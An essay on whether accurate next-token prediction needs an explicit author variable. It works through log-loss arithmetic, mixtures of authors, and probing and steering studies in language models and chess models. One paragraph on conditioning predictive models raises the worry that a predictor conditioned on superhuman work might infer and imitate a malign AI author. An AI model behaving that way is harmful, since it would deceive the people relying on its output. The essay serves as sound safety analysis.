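# Does accurate next-token prediction require an explicit author variable?

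## What next-token prediction asks for and what counts as an author variable

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. Developers train this next-token predictor on an enormous body of text, most of it written by many different kinds of people and a growing part by other language models. Different writers continue the same sentence differently, so a predictor can do better if its predictions reflect who is writing. People who disagree about whether it must also contain some representation of who wrote the text often mean different things by "requires" and "author".

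### Log loss

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model formally as just a conditional distribution over next tokens given a context. Training adjusts the model to lower its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit for a token given probability 1/2, two bits for a token given 1/4, and zero for a token the model was certain of.

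For example, the next token after a particular opening on a medical forum might be "hypertension" in 74 of every 100 posts and "high", as in "high blood pressure", in the other 26. A predictor that gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26 has a loss of 0.43 bits when the token is "hypertension" and 1.94 bits when it is "high", for an average of 0.83 bits. A predictor that splits its probability evenly always has a loss of 1 bit. One that gives "hypertension" 0.95 and "high" 0.05 has a loss of only 0.07 bits when the token is "hypertension" but 4.3 bits when it is "high", and its average of 1.18 bits is worse than that of the even split.

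Predicting 0.74 and 0.26 gives the lowest average log loss, because that loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) sets out the conditions under which training should produce this match: enough data, an expressive enough network and effective optimisation. Real models meet those conditions only roughly. The loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so two networks that compute 0.74 in entirely different ways have the same loss.

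### The corpus as a mixture of authors

Suppose now that clinicians write half of the forum's posts and patients the other half. At this point in a post, clinicians write "hypertension" nine times in ten and patients once in ten. The probability of the next token then splits up by author:

p(next | text) = sum over authors of p(author | text) × p(next | author, text)

The factor p(author | text) is the posterior over authors, the probability of each possible author given the text so far. Bayes' rule multiplies each author's share of the corpus (the prior) by how often that author produces such a text, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If clinicians and patients have equal shares of the corpus and clinicians produce this opening four times as often, the posterior is 0.8 for a clinician and 0.2 for a patient. A further sentence that clinicians are also four times as likely to write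 would raise the 0.8 to 0.94.

The other factor, p(next | author, text), is the probability of what a given author would write next. It still depends on the text, because knowing that the author is a clinician doesn't tell you whether the post is about blood pressure or knees. *Authorship clustering using multi-headed recurrent neural networks* (2016) builds on this factor, on the premise that a model trained only on one author's work should predict that author's other texts better than a model trained on someone else's. For the forum, the whole sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, the figure that minimised the loss.

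*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with a hidden "concept" in place of the author. A concept is a property of a whole document, such as being a short biography that runs from name to nationality to occupation. The paper aims to explain how a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. It proves that, if the concepts differ enough, the weight on every wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks towards zero as the examples accumulate. But the proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so it shows what that distribution implies without establishing what a network computes to match it.

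The mixture formula is true of any corpus, however one sorts it. If we sort the forum's posts by the weekday on which people wrote them, the formula is still correct and contains a posterior over weekdays, but this doesn't show that a good predictor must contain a weekday variable. Distinguishing authors is much more useful than distinguishing weekdays because authors make much more difference to the next token, but the formula doesn't show that. The data can also be described without a hidden variable. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) considers a document in which the word "bar" changes what is likely much later on. A statistician can model this as long-range dependence between words or as a hidden context attached to the document, and the paper chooses the hidden context.

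### Three claims inside one word

"Accurate prediction requires the author" can mean any of the following:

1. The data have authors.
2. The model's internal state carries information about them.
3. The model has an explicit author variable.

It is almost trivially true that training data have authors, though there are complications. Andreas points out that training corpora also contain text from automated processes, and an encyclopaedia entry may have forty authors. Still, authorship is a fact about where text comes from, and it holds whether or not a model is trained on that text.

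The claim about information is that the numbers a network computes at each position in a text can carry information about the author, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this comparison. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's internal state. This claim is only slightly stronger than the one about data, because a text's wording already reveals something about its author, and any internal state that preserves enough of the wording will reveal it too.

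Information about authorship can be easy to extract from a text, as Laubrock (2026) shows in *Represented but misread*. He trained probes on six models and their later versions to tell whether German texts were written by humans or AI. On chat messages cut to 25 words, the probes reached a median sensitivity (d′) of 1.35, where guessing scores zero. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 1.73. A probe on the averaged input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the network does any processing, reached 1.48. The probes' success is therefore very little evidence of what the networks had done with the texts.

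An explicit author variable is a part of a model's internal state that can be identified as representing the author, separated from the rest, and shown to drive predictions. Some models are built with one. In *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019), an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text in sequence) receives a vector for the author at a given date. The vector is designed to hold everything specific to that author. General-purpose language models are not built with an author variable, so if they have one, it emerged in training. Author information can also be implicit, meaning that it shapes predictions without occupying a separate part of the internal state. Or a network might compute some other summary of the text that predicts equally well, known as a predictive sufficient statistic.

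### Three tests of explicitness

The definition of an explicit author variable contains three conditions, and each is something an experimenter can check.

The readout test checks whether a probe can recover the author from a model's internal state. Andreas ran it on an LSTM trained on a toy corpus, an imaginary encyclopaedia of 10,000 articles with ten propositions each. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Although the training data had no author labels, a linear classifier on the LSTM's state at the fifth token recovered the author type for 98% of held-out articles.

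Passing this test isn't enough, since *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recover linguistic properties from models that cannot use those properties for their task. Other readouts may also disagree with a probe. One can prompt the model for an answer or compute a score from its probabilities. In Laubrock's experiments, the models' prompted answers often failed to distinguish texts that the probes separated well.

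The separation test is whether the author part can be separated from topic, genre and everything else in the text. One way to check is to fit a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. Laubrock's probes fitted on newspaper articles ranked human and AI text in the wrong order when applied to the chat messages, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the two Gemma models. Probes fitted on the chat messages transferred weakly to the articles. He concludes that no single direction in the internal state marks AI authorship across text types.

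The evidence is more mixed for the style of individual writers. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite an author's text to reverse one aspect at a time, such as tone or perspective, and recorded how the internal state differed between the original style and the rewrite. The resulting directions shared an "authorship backbone", but their remaining components conflicted and also carried information about style. I would not rely heavily on the backbone as evidence.

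Every contrast compares text in the author's style with a model's rewrite, so the directions may be similar partly because they all reflect the difference between an original and a rewrite, regardless of author.

The change test checks whether altering the supposed author part changes the output as a change of author would. It corresponds to the philosopher Harding's use criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises as the requirement that the system use the information to perform its task. When Andreas set his network's initial state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Tran and colleagues added their combined direction to a model's internal state while it rewrote a text. By automatic measures of style, the result was usually closer to the target author than the results of earlier methods that steer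 along a single direction.

Andreas's network passes the readout and change tests, but it wasn't really tested for separation, because his encyclopaedia contains only propositions and so had no topic or genre that could be confused with author type. A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas recounts, comes closer to passing all three tests. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, one neuron out of 4,096 predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing it to an extreme value set the sentiment of the reviews that the network generated. But that neuron tracks an author's attitude to a product, which is much narrower than an author variable.

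### How finely to sort authors

An "author" in the mixture formula can be defined as a named person, a type of writer (clinician or patient, expert or novice), or a human as opposed to an AI. The formula holds under each definition, but a distinction between authors can lower the loss only if it affects the next token.

Evidence about identifying authors at one level of detail need not apply at another. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single text, without tools or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four questions: whether a human or an AI wrote the prose, which lab's model wrote an AI text, which specific model wrote it, and who wrote an anonymous peer review for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference.

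| Model | Human or AI | Lab | Exact model | Named reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.4 | 59.9 | 10.7 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3 | 49.7 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 44.8 | 7.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4 | 22.6 | 0.1 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

Random guessing would get half of the human-or-AI questions right and almost none of the others, so the scores are better compared between rows than between columns. GPT-6.1 Sol is one point behind Fable 5.2 at telling human from AI prose, but it names fewer than half as many reviewers and almost never names the exact model.

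Naming a writer also depends on having seen that person's writing before. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. A model can recognise that a cardiologist wrote a text without being able to say which cardiologist. Even the broadest category of author can be ambiguous, because one party can supply the ideas and another the words. When a human had the ideas and an AI wrote the prose, Fable 5.2's accuracy on the prose fell to 81%.

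### Base models, post-trained models and conditioned predictors

It also matters whether the evidence comes from a base model or a post-trained one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how pre-training on prediction alone usually yields a base model, which post-training then adjusts on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies fit what the developer wants. Everything above about log loss applies directly to base models. Post-training has other aims and can change a model's answers about authorship. Across Laubrock's six model families, it lowered the sensitivity of those answers by 0.34 on average, so a post-trained assistant's score is an unreliable guide to its base model.

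A conditioned predictor is given a chosen text as if it had been observed, and predicts what would follow it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting and some kinds of fine-tuning as conditioning. In the mixture formula, the chosen text enters the posterior over authors as evidence, even though an experimenter made it up. Such a text can be very unlike anything in the corpus. Xie and colleagues give a mild example: a prompt that lists people and their nationalities jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which an ordinary biography would hardly ever do.

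The question about author variables grew out of a plan by Hubinger and colleagues to get useful work, such as AI safety research, from a powerful predictive model by conditioning it on circumstances in which humans would produce that work. They feared that asking for superhuman work would backfire, because work beyond what humans are likely to produce is evidence that an AI wrote it. The model would then predict what that AI would write, and the AI might be malign. So it matters whether predictors infer authors. A model's poor score at telling human texts from AI texts would be reassuring only if a predictor that inferred authors would have to score well.

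## The case that good prediction requires inferring the author

The simplest argument that a next-token predictor infers authors is that it would predict badly otherwise. The text so far is evidence about who is writing, and a predictor that ignores this evidence has a higher log loss wherever the possible authors would continue the text differently. Several people have made this argument, but they disagree about how much can be concluded from it about the network's internals.

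### Who makes the argument, and how firmly

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who posts on forums as gwern, made the argument in a comment to another user, eggsyntax, and used that comment as the example. Suppose a base model is predicting the comment one token at a time, and the text doesn't state which of the two wrote it. Branwen argues that the model maintains a latent variable (a quantity that appears nowhere in the text) for how certain it is of the author, because the author's identity is so useful for prediction, and that its confidence that gwern is the author rises with each further token.

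Branwen adds that only the model is uncertain about who is writing. The writer knew from the start, so the model doesn't improve its predictions by allowing for a writer who might turn into eggsyntax halfway through. It predicts best by treating each candidate as an ordinary, consistent writer and inferring which one fits the text. This is the boldest version of the claim because it puts a specific quantity inside the network, but it is an illustration with no experiment behind it.

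Andreas writes that a reliable model of a corpus whose authors hold incompatible beliefs "must infer the likely author of a prefix" to choose later statements that the same author would make. He extends the point to ordinary text with the prefix "The best evidence that rutabagas are", which a model can produce using only grammar and general knowledge. If the next word is "sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe, and the training data presumably contain text from very few such believers.

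That "must" applies to an idealised model. Andreas claims only that real models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that these representations influence what the models write. He opens with a GPT-3 sample that rules out a much stronger claim. Its narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also remembers her always making it for them as a child, which no author with coherent memories would have written.

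Marks and colleagues apply the argument to individuals. They write that continuing a speech by Barack Obama "requires having a model of Barack Obama", and that continuing a forum thread requires simulating its participants, including their goals and writing styles. They also extend the argument to fictional characters. In one example, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A good continuation depends on what Linda and David each want, and on what the story's implied author is doing with them.

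A large collection of associations between the openings of Barack Obama's speeches and what usually follows would count as "having a model of Barack Obama" in the everyday sense, and it needn't contain any part that represents him. Marks and colleagues are closer to Branwen's view when they describe pre-trained models as implicitly maintaining a distribution over what sort of author wrote a text. But that description is part of a strict view of fine-tuning, and they think its consequences go somewhat beyond the evidence.

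Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the characteristics of a speaker that persist across documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them "can make a speaker's text easier to predict". They attribute to others the hypothesis that pre-training therefore teaches models to simulate personas.

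### Two authors and a hundred tokens

A small corpus shows how much prediction can improve with evidence about the author. Two authors, A and B, each wrote half of its texts, using only 1s and 0s. A writes "1" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, regardless of what came before.

Before the first token, the best prediction is 0.5. Suppose the first token is "1". A was nine times as likely as B to write it, so the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of A. The mixture formula gives the probability of another "1" as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After "1, 1" the odds for A are 81 to 1 and the probability of a third "1" is about 0.89. This probability can approach 0.9 but never pass it, because A writes "1" with probability 0.9. If the second token had been "0", the odds would have gone back to even.

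The 0.82 also illustrates Branwen's point about where the uncertainty lies. The figure averages over two authors whose habits never change, neither of whom writes "1" 82% of the time, and further tokens soon move it towards 0.9 or 0.1.

The table compares the average log loss of five predictors on texts of 100 tokens.

| Predictor | Average cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Assumes that A is writing | 173.7 |
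| Always predicts 0.5 | 100 |
| Picks an author after the first token and never reconsiders | 72.5 |
| Updates on the whole text so far | at most 47.9 |
| Knows the author in advance | 46.9 |

For any text, the updating predictor's total loss is at most one bit higher than it would be if the author were given in advance. The predictor's probability for a whole text is the average of the probabilities under A and B. It is therefore at least half the probability under the true author, and halving a probability adds exactly one bit of loss. Most of the extra loss comes early. The average loss is 1 bit on the first token, 0.68 on the second and 0.59 on the third, and then approaches 0.47, the average loss when the author is given.

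Predictors that commit to one author do much worse. Always assuming A is worse than ignoring authorship, because each text by B then incurs about 300 bits of loss. Even the predictor that waits for one token before committing picks the wrong author for one text in ten, and its loss on each of those is nearly as high. Keeping a posterior over authors therefore gives a lower log loss than committing to one too early.

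Whether A or B wrote a text is a yes-or-no fact, so the mutual information between text and author can't exceed one bit. Yet using the evidence about that fact saves about 52 bits, because it improves the prediction of nearly every token. This is the strongest argument for author inference, since it gives good reason to expect training to produce some knowledge of the author.

The example favours the argument in two ways, though. First, A and B are very different. If A wrote "1" with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, even a predictor that knew the author in advance would save less than one bit over 100 tokens, and training would put very little pressure on a network to distinguish them. Second, the author is the only thing that connects one token to another in this corpus, so every bit saved must come from evidence about the author. In ordinary text, grammar and topic connect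 the tokens too, so a language model's low log loss there doesn't show how much of its success depends on inferring the author.

### An encyclopaedia and some dice

The arithmetic describes an ideal predictor, but an imaginary encyclopaedia that Andreas built can help show whether a trained network does anything similar. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both. Each type wrote a third of the encyclopaedia, and each article had a single author. The encyclopaedia as a whole therefore contradicts itself, but each A-type or B-type article reflects only one set of beliefs.

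When Andreas had the trained LSTM generate articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. If the A-type and B-type authors' sets of propositions were equally large and didn't overlap, a network that ignored the author and chose each of an article's ten propositions independently would produce an article consistent with an A-type or B-type author only once in 512 attempts.

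The same assumption helps to interpret the linear probe's 98% accuracy at the fifth token. If each proposition is one token, an ideal reader of the first five would name the right type 97.9% of the time. The errors come from the one O-type article in sixteen that opens with five propositions from the same side. Under this assumption, the network's state preserved nearly everything the text had revealed about its author. But a classifier that checked the five propositions against the two sets would do just as well, so the probe's accuracy is evidence only that the network retained the propositions.

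The evidence that the LSTM used this information comes from the intervention on its starting state. When that state was set to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type and the rest was O-type, so the share of B-type text fell from a third to nothing. The intervention did change the author type of the output, but the average also comes from states in which the network has just read many A-type propositions. Setting the starting state to that average might change a separate author variable, or it might just put the network in the state it would be in after reading such propositions. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart in a corpus where authors differ only in their propositions.

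*Language Models as Agent Models* also describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who asked full-sized models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so the models must have been using the prompts as evidence about what kind of person was answering, or at least about what kind of document they were in.

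*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) turns this into a hypothesis about internal states. Its model of the corpus has one more level than the encyclopaedia. Writers or outlets produce text, and groups of them share a persona, as the *New York Times* and the BBC share many beliefs and a similar style. The paper hypothesizes that language models infer whether a text comes from a truthful or an untruthful group, represent this in their internal state, and continue the text accordingly. The researchers tested this by training linear probes on each layer to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, and used synthetic data to trace such a representation to how writers are grouped in the corpus. They leave open whether the truthful persona represents truth itself or only the superficial features of truthful writing.

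The experiment closest to the two-author corpus uses dice. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small six-layer transformers to predict the rolls of biased dice. Each sequence came from one die in a fixed collection, with no label identifying the die. After many rolls, the network's internal state contained a component characteristic of that die, separate from the component for the latest roll. After only a few rolls, it contained a blend of the components for different dice, weighted approximately by each die's posterior probability. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a transformer whose states have this form needs only two more layers to turn them into nearly optimal predictions.

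This result matches Branwen's description about as closely as an experiment could. The networks developed a posterior that no one had built into them, and it can be separated from the rest of their internal state. Yan and colleagues found some evidence of the same thing in a larger model. As they gave an instruction-tuned language model more evidence about a persona, similar weights in its internal state changed much as a posterior would.

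Yan and colleagues also tested the same networks on dice from outside the training collection. Networks that had trained on enough different dice could often predict these well too, without matching the sequence to any die from training. They did this by keeping statistics, such as the frequency of each face, in an almost entirely separate part of the state. And in a corpus where the hidden source was a long string of brackets scattered through random tokens, the state never developed a component for each source. Whether training produces a variable for the source evidently depends on how many sources there are and how they shape the text.

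### The sentiment neuron

Real authors differ in more complicated ways than dice do. Product reviews are a convenient intermediate case, because reviewers disagree about products but each review is mostly consistent. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the LSTM in which a single neuron tracks whether a review is favourable. It read Amazon reviews one byte at a time, without their star ratings. A threshold on that neuron classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 neurons was only slightly better, at 92.88%. The researchers concluded that this neuron held nearly all the network's information about sentiment.

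Fixing the neuron's value also controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated, although negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. Andreas cites this as evidence that a language model can infer something about a writer's intentions and then use it.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, dispute the idea that the sentiment neuron holds nearly all of the information. When they removed it from the features available to the classifier, accuracy on IMDb fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of shorter film reviews, accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87%. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on the short reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most were more accurate than a classifier using only the sentiment neuron. So a single neuron can be an excellent predictor of a property even when many other neurons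 also carry information about it. Because they removed the neuron only from the classifier's input, their results don't show how much the LSTM relied on it for its own predictions.

Another test by Radford and colleagues raises more doubt about whether the network was tracking the writer. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every short test review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, close to guessing. One added word shouldn't change a sensible estimate of a reviewer's opinion that much. They describe the neuron as tracking the "local sentiment of the review", which fits this result better than a lasting attitude does.

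They also leave open why the neuron appeared. They suggest that sentiment may be very useful for predicting reviews, which is Branwen and Andreas's argument on a small scale. Another possibility they raise is that the way an LSTM updates its state favors storing a property in a single neuron. Later work on other models makes it less likely that the whole result is a quirk of LSTMs. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that, in a range of language models, a single direction (a fixed pattern across many neurons) captures most of the sentiment of a text, and that intervening on it has the expected effects.

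### Player skill in chess

Chess has an advantage over reviews because players have Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, so a researcher can check an estimate of the "author" against a number. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers only to predict the next character in text transcripts of 16 million games from the website Lichess, without giving them the players' ratings or the rules of chess. Weak and strong players often choose different moves in the same position, so a good predictor should take into account how well the players have been playing.

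Karvonen trained a linear probe on the larger model's internal states to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 69.3%, so a good part of the accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

The interventions are more informative. He averaged the model's internal states over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". He then added this vector to the model's states or subtracted it while the model played 5,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish at a weak setting. The table gives the larger model's win rate, counting a draw as half a win.

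| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the model played far worse after 20 random moves. Adding the skill vector restored much of its strength, so it could evidently play these unfamiliar positions better than it had been. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of bad players, and that the model therefore predicted more bad moves. In support of this, his probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. If he is right, the model inferred an author from text that no real player would have produced, and then imitated that author.

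The vector clearly changes the model's play, but it may not represent the player's skill. Strong and weak players reach different positions by the middle of a game, so the difference between the two averages may also reflect those positions. Subtracting the vector made the model lose, though at least 98% of its moves remained legal. But a player can lose at chess in many ways, and a win rate can't show whether the weakened model made the mistakes that weak humans make.

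Later chess models imitate weak players directly because their designers supply the player's rating as an input. The Maia models predict which move a human of a given rating would make. This rating is an explicit author variable, so researchers can study its effects without first having to find it.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) examined Maia-3, which converts a rating into a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong. A rating of 2500 is an even mixture of the two. Changing the rating moves the input along a straight line without changing the network's weights. As Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the computation behind a move shifted towards later layers, by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks (moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once) and by about half a layer for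 forks by other pieces. The computation behind the model's preferred blunders also shifted later. An author variable can therefore enter a network as a single number and still influence the output through changes in many places. Someone who looked only at those changes might well conclude that there was no such variable.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside Maia-2 when it imitates a weak player. The study used more than a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Even at low ratings, the model still represents what a weak player would overlook. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely varied with the rating.

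The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final internal state into a move. In the lowest rating group, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on states from the highest rating still raised it to 80.0%, so the gain hardly depended on training with low-rating states. The internal state already contained the information needed for a good move, and the rating mostly affected how the network used it. Jiao and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that language models work the same way.

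Even so, their result makes inferring the author look more manageable. A network that predicts many authors can hold one body of knowledge about the subject and a comparatively small amount of information about how the present author would apply it, rather than a complete model of each author. But the Maia models receive this information from outside. Of the chess experiments, only Karvonen's bears on whether a network infers it from the text.

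### From using the evidence to having a variable

Part of the argument is certain. If two openings have different likely continuations because they suggest different authors, a predictor with the lowest possible log loss must make different predictions for them, so its internal states must carry some information about the author.

Log loss doesn't require the information to be represented as an estimate of the author. Even in the example of two authors writing 1s and 0s, a count of the symbols would work as well. Real networks also may not find the best solution, whatever its form. Andreas points out that learning hidden variables without labels is hard, and that decades of attempts to learn grammars this way have often converged on the wrong ones.

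A supporter of the stronger claim can argue that estimating the author leaves a network with less to learn. Suppose that 20 features of a text's opening reveal something about its author, and that the author affects 50 kinds of choice later on. A network that connects every feature directly to every choice has to learn 1,000 connections. If it first combines the features into an estimate of the author and then connects that estimate to the choices, it has to learn only 70. It can also make predictions about combinations it has never seen, such as how an author with this vocabulary and these opinions would use a semicolon. Networks have limited capacity and data, so training should tend to favour the arrangement with fewer connections.

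This is a good reason to expect some shared summary of the author, and the dice experiment shows that training can produce one. It is a weaker reason to expect a single author variable in a model of ordinary text. The saving is largest when every feature helps predict every choice through the same fact about the author, as it does for dice. In ordinary writing, the spelling "colour" is strong evidence that the writer will also use the British spelling "favour", but very weak evidence about whether the writer understands blood pressure. A network could keep separate estimates of dialect, expertise and mood, and use each to predict the choices it affects, without combining them into a single author variable. Sentiment and chess skill, the best examples from real human data, are both narrow attributes.

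A model may also be unable to report the information it uses to predict text. In Laubrock's experiments, the models' answers often failed to reflect authorship information that probes could recover. To show that a language model has an explicit author variable, an experimenter would have to change the supposed variable without changing the topic, and find that spelling, vocabulary, opinions and typical mistakes all shifted together to those of another writer.

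## The case that a predictor needs the information but not a separate variable

Evidence about the author improves a predictor only by making some later tokens more likely and others less. A network can therefore lose track of who the author is, as long as it keeps enough to make the same predictions. Statisticians call a summary that keeps enough a predictive sufficient statistic. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, define it with one equation, which a summary s of the text so far has to satisfy:

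p(next | text) = p(next | s(text))

A predictor that has s needs nothing else from the text to reach the lowest possible log loss. The equation has no term for an author. In ordinary writing, a posterior over authors wouldn't satisfy it, because the next token also depends on the topic.

### Counting instead of naming

In the corpus of two authors who write only 1s and 0s, A writes "1" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each "1" multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, and each "0" divides them by nine. The odds therefore depend only on a counter d, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. They are 9^d to 1, which gives:

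p(next is "1") = (0.9 × 9^d + 0.1) / (9^d + 1)

| Text so far | d | Probability that A is writing | Probability that the next token is "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| (nothing) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

A programmer who had never heard of A and B could build this predictor. It adds one for every "1", subtracts one for every "0", and looks up the prediction for that total. It always makes the same predictions as a predictor that keeps a posterior over authors, so its log loss is the same.

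But the counter carries all the information about the author that the text contains. The posterior probability that A is writing is 9^d / (9^d + 1), so d determines it exactly. The prediction also determines it, since subtracting 0.1 from 0.82 and dividing by 0.8 gives the 0.9 in the table. Every optimal predictor of this corpus therefore reveals the posterior, whatever its design. The counter would also pass two of the three tests for an explicit author variable. A probe could read the author from d, and raising d from −2 to 2 would change predictions suited to B into predictions suited to A. The remaining test doesn't apply because the corpus contains nothing from which to separate the author.

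Whether to call d an "author variable" is therefore partly a matter of taste in this example. It becomes more than a matter of taste if we add a third, equally common author who writes 1s and 0s equally often. Before the first token, d is zero and the best prediction is 0.5. Both values are the same after "1, 0", but the probability that the new author is writing has risen from 0.33 to 0.58. If the next token is a "1", the best prediction for the token after it is 0.71 if the text was empty before that "1" and 0.63 if it was "1, 0". A predictor now needs the length of the text as well as d, and we can no longer work out the posterior from a single next-token probability.

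A slightly imperfect counter makes a bigger difference. In the two-author case, if a network's counter stops at 3 and −3, its long-run loss on texts from the corpus is only about 0.0014 bits per token higher than the full counter's, so there is very little for training to correct. But after a text of 60 ones followed by six zeros, the full counter is at 54, which gives "1" a probability of 0.9. The limited counter has dropped from 3 to −3, which gives "1" a probability of 0.1. Author A writes six zeros in a row only once in a million attempts, so such texts barely affect the training loss. Two predictors can therefore be almost equally good on ordinary text but continue a strange text as different authors would.

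### An urn and a coin

The counter was designed for a corpus with authors, but an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya gives the same kind of predictions with no hidden cause. The urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats.

The probability of drawing black, black, white is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is 1/12. Black, white, black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many of each colour it contains.

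Suppose a coin has "black" on one side and "white" on the other, and its bias is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the coin lands black with probability p, then black, black, white has probability p²(1 − p), which averages to 1/12 over all biases. The urn gives the same probability for this sequence and every other. Under either description, the probability of black on the next draw is the number of blacks so far plus one, divided by the number of draws so far plus two.

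The coin's bias is a hidden cause, fixed before the first toss, which an observer gradually learns. The urn has no hidden cause. Its contents are visible, and each draw changes them. Yet a record of colours, however long, would not help anyone decide whether the coin or the urn produced it.

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti generalizes this. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items doesn't change its probability. The theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two colours has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias is drawn from some distribution. Such a sequence can therefore always be described as having a hidden cause, even if no such cause exists in the world.

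The theorem requires a sequence that is infinite, or at least extendable without limit. If someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one black and one white, without returning them, black-white and white-black each have probability 1/2. The draws are exchangeable, but no coin could imitate them, because any coin can land on the same colour twice. It also doesn't cover ordinary text, where "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different probabilities.

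Even so, it is a reason not to infer mechanisms from predictions. A network that predicts as if it had a posterior over authors may work more like the urn, with each British spelling simply raising the probability of further British spellings. Finding only tallies of spellings inside a network also doesn't show that it lacks information about the author, because the tallies may determine the posterior just as d does.

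### What an embedding should hold

Zhang and colleagues use this theory to predict what researchers should find inside a network. A network converts the text so far into an embedding, a list of numbers, and its final layers convert the embedding into probabilities for the next token. They prove that, for exchangeable sequences, if the predictions are exactly right at every length, the embedding is a sufficient statistic for the hidden parameter that generated the sequence, so it determines the posterior over that parameter. The proof is short because statisticians had already shown that, for such sequences, a summary sufficient for prediction is also sufficient for inferring the parameter.

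They then work out what the embedding needs to hold for three kinds of data. If the items are independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, it needs the usual statistics, such as the mean and the spread. If the data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, it needs the posterior over the hidden state. If the items come from one of a finite list of sources, it needs the posterior over that list. The two-author corpus is of the third kind, and its embedding meets this requirement if it holds the posterior, d, or anything else from which one could calculate the posterior.

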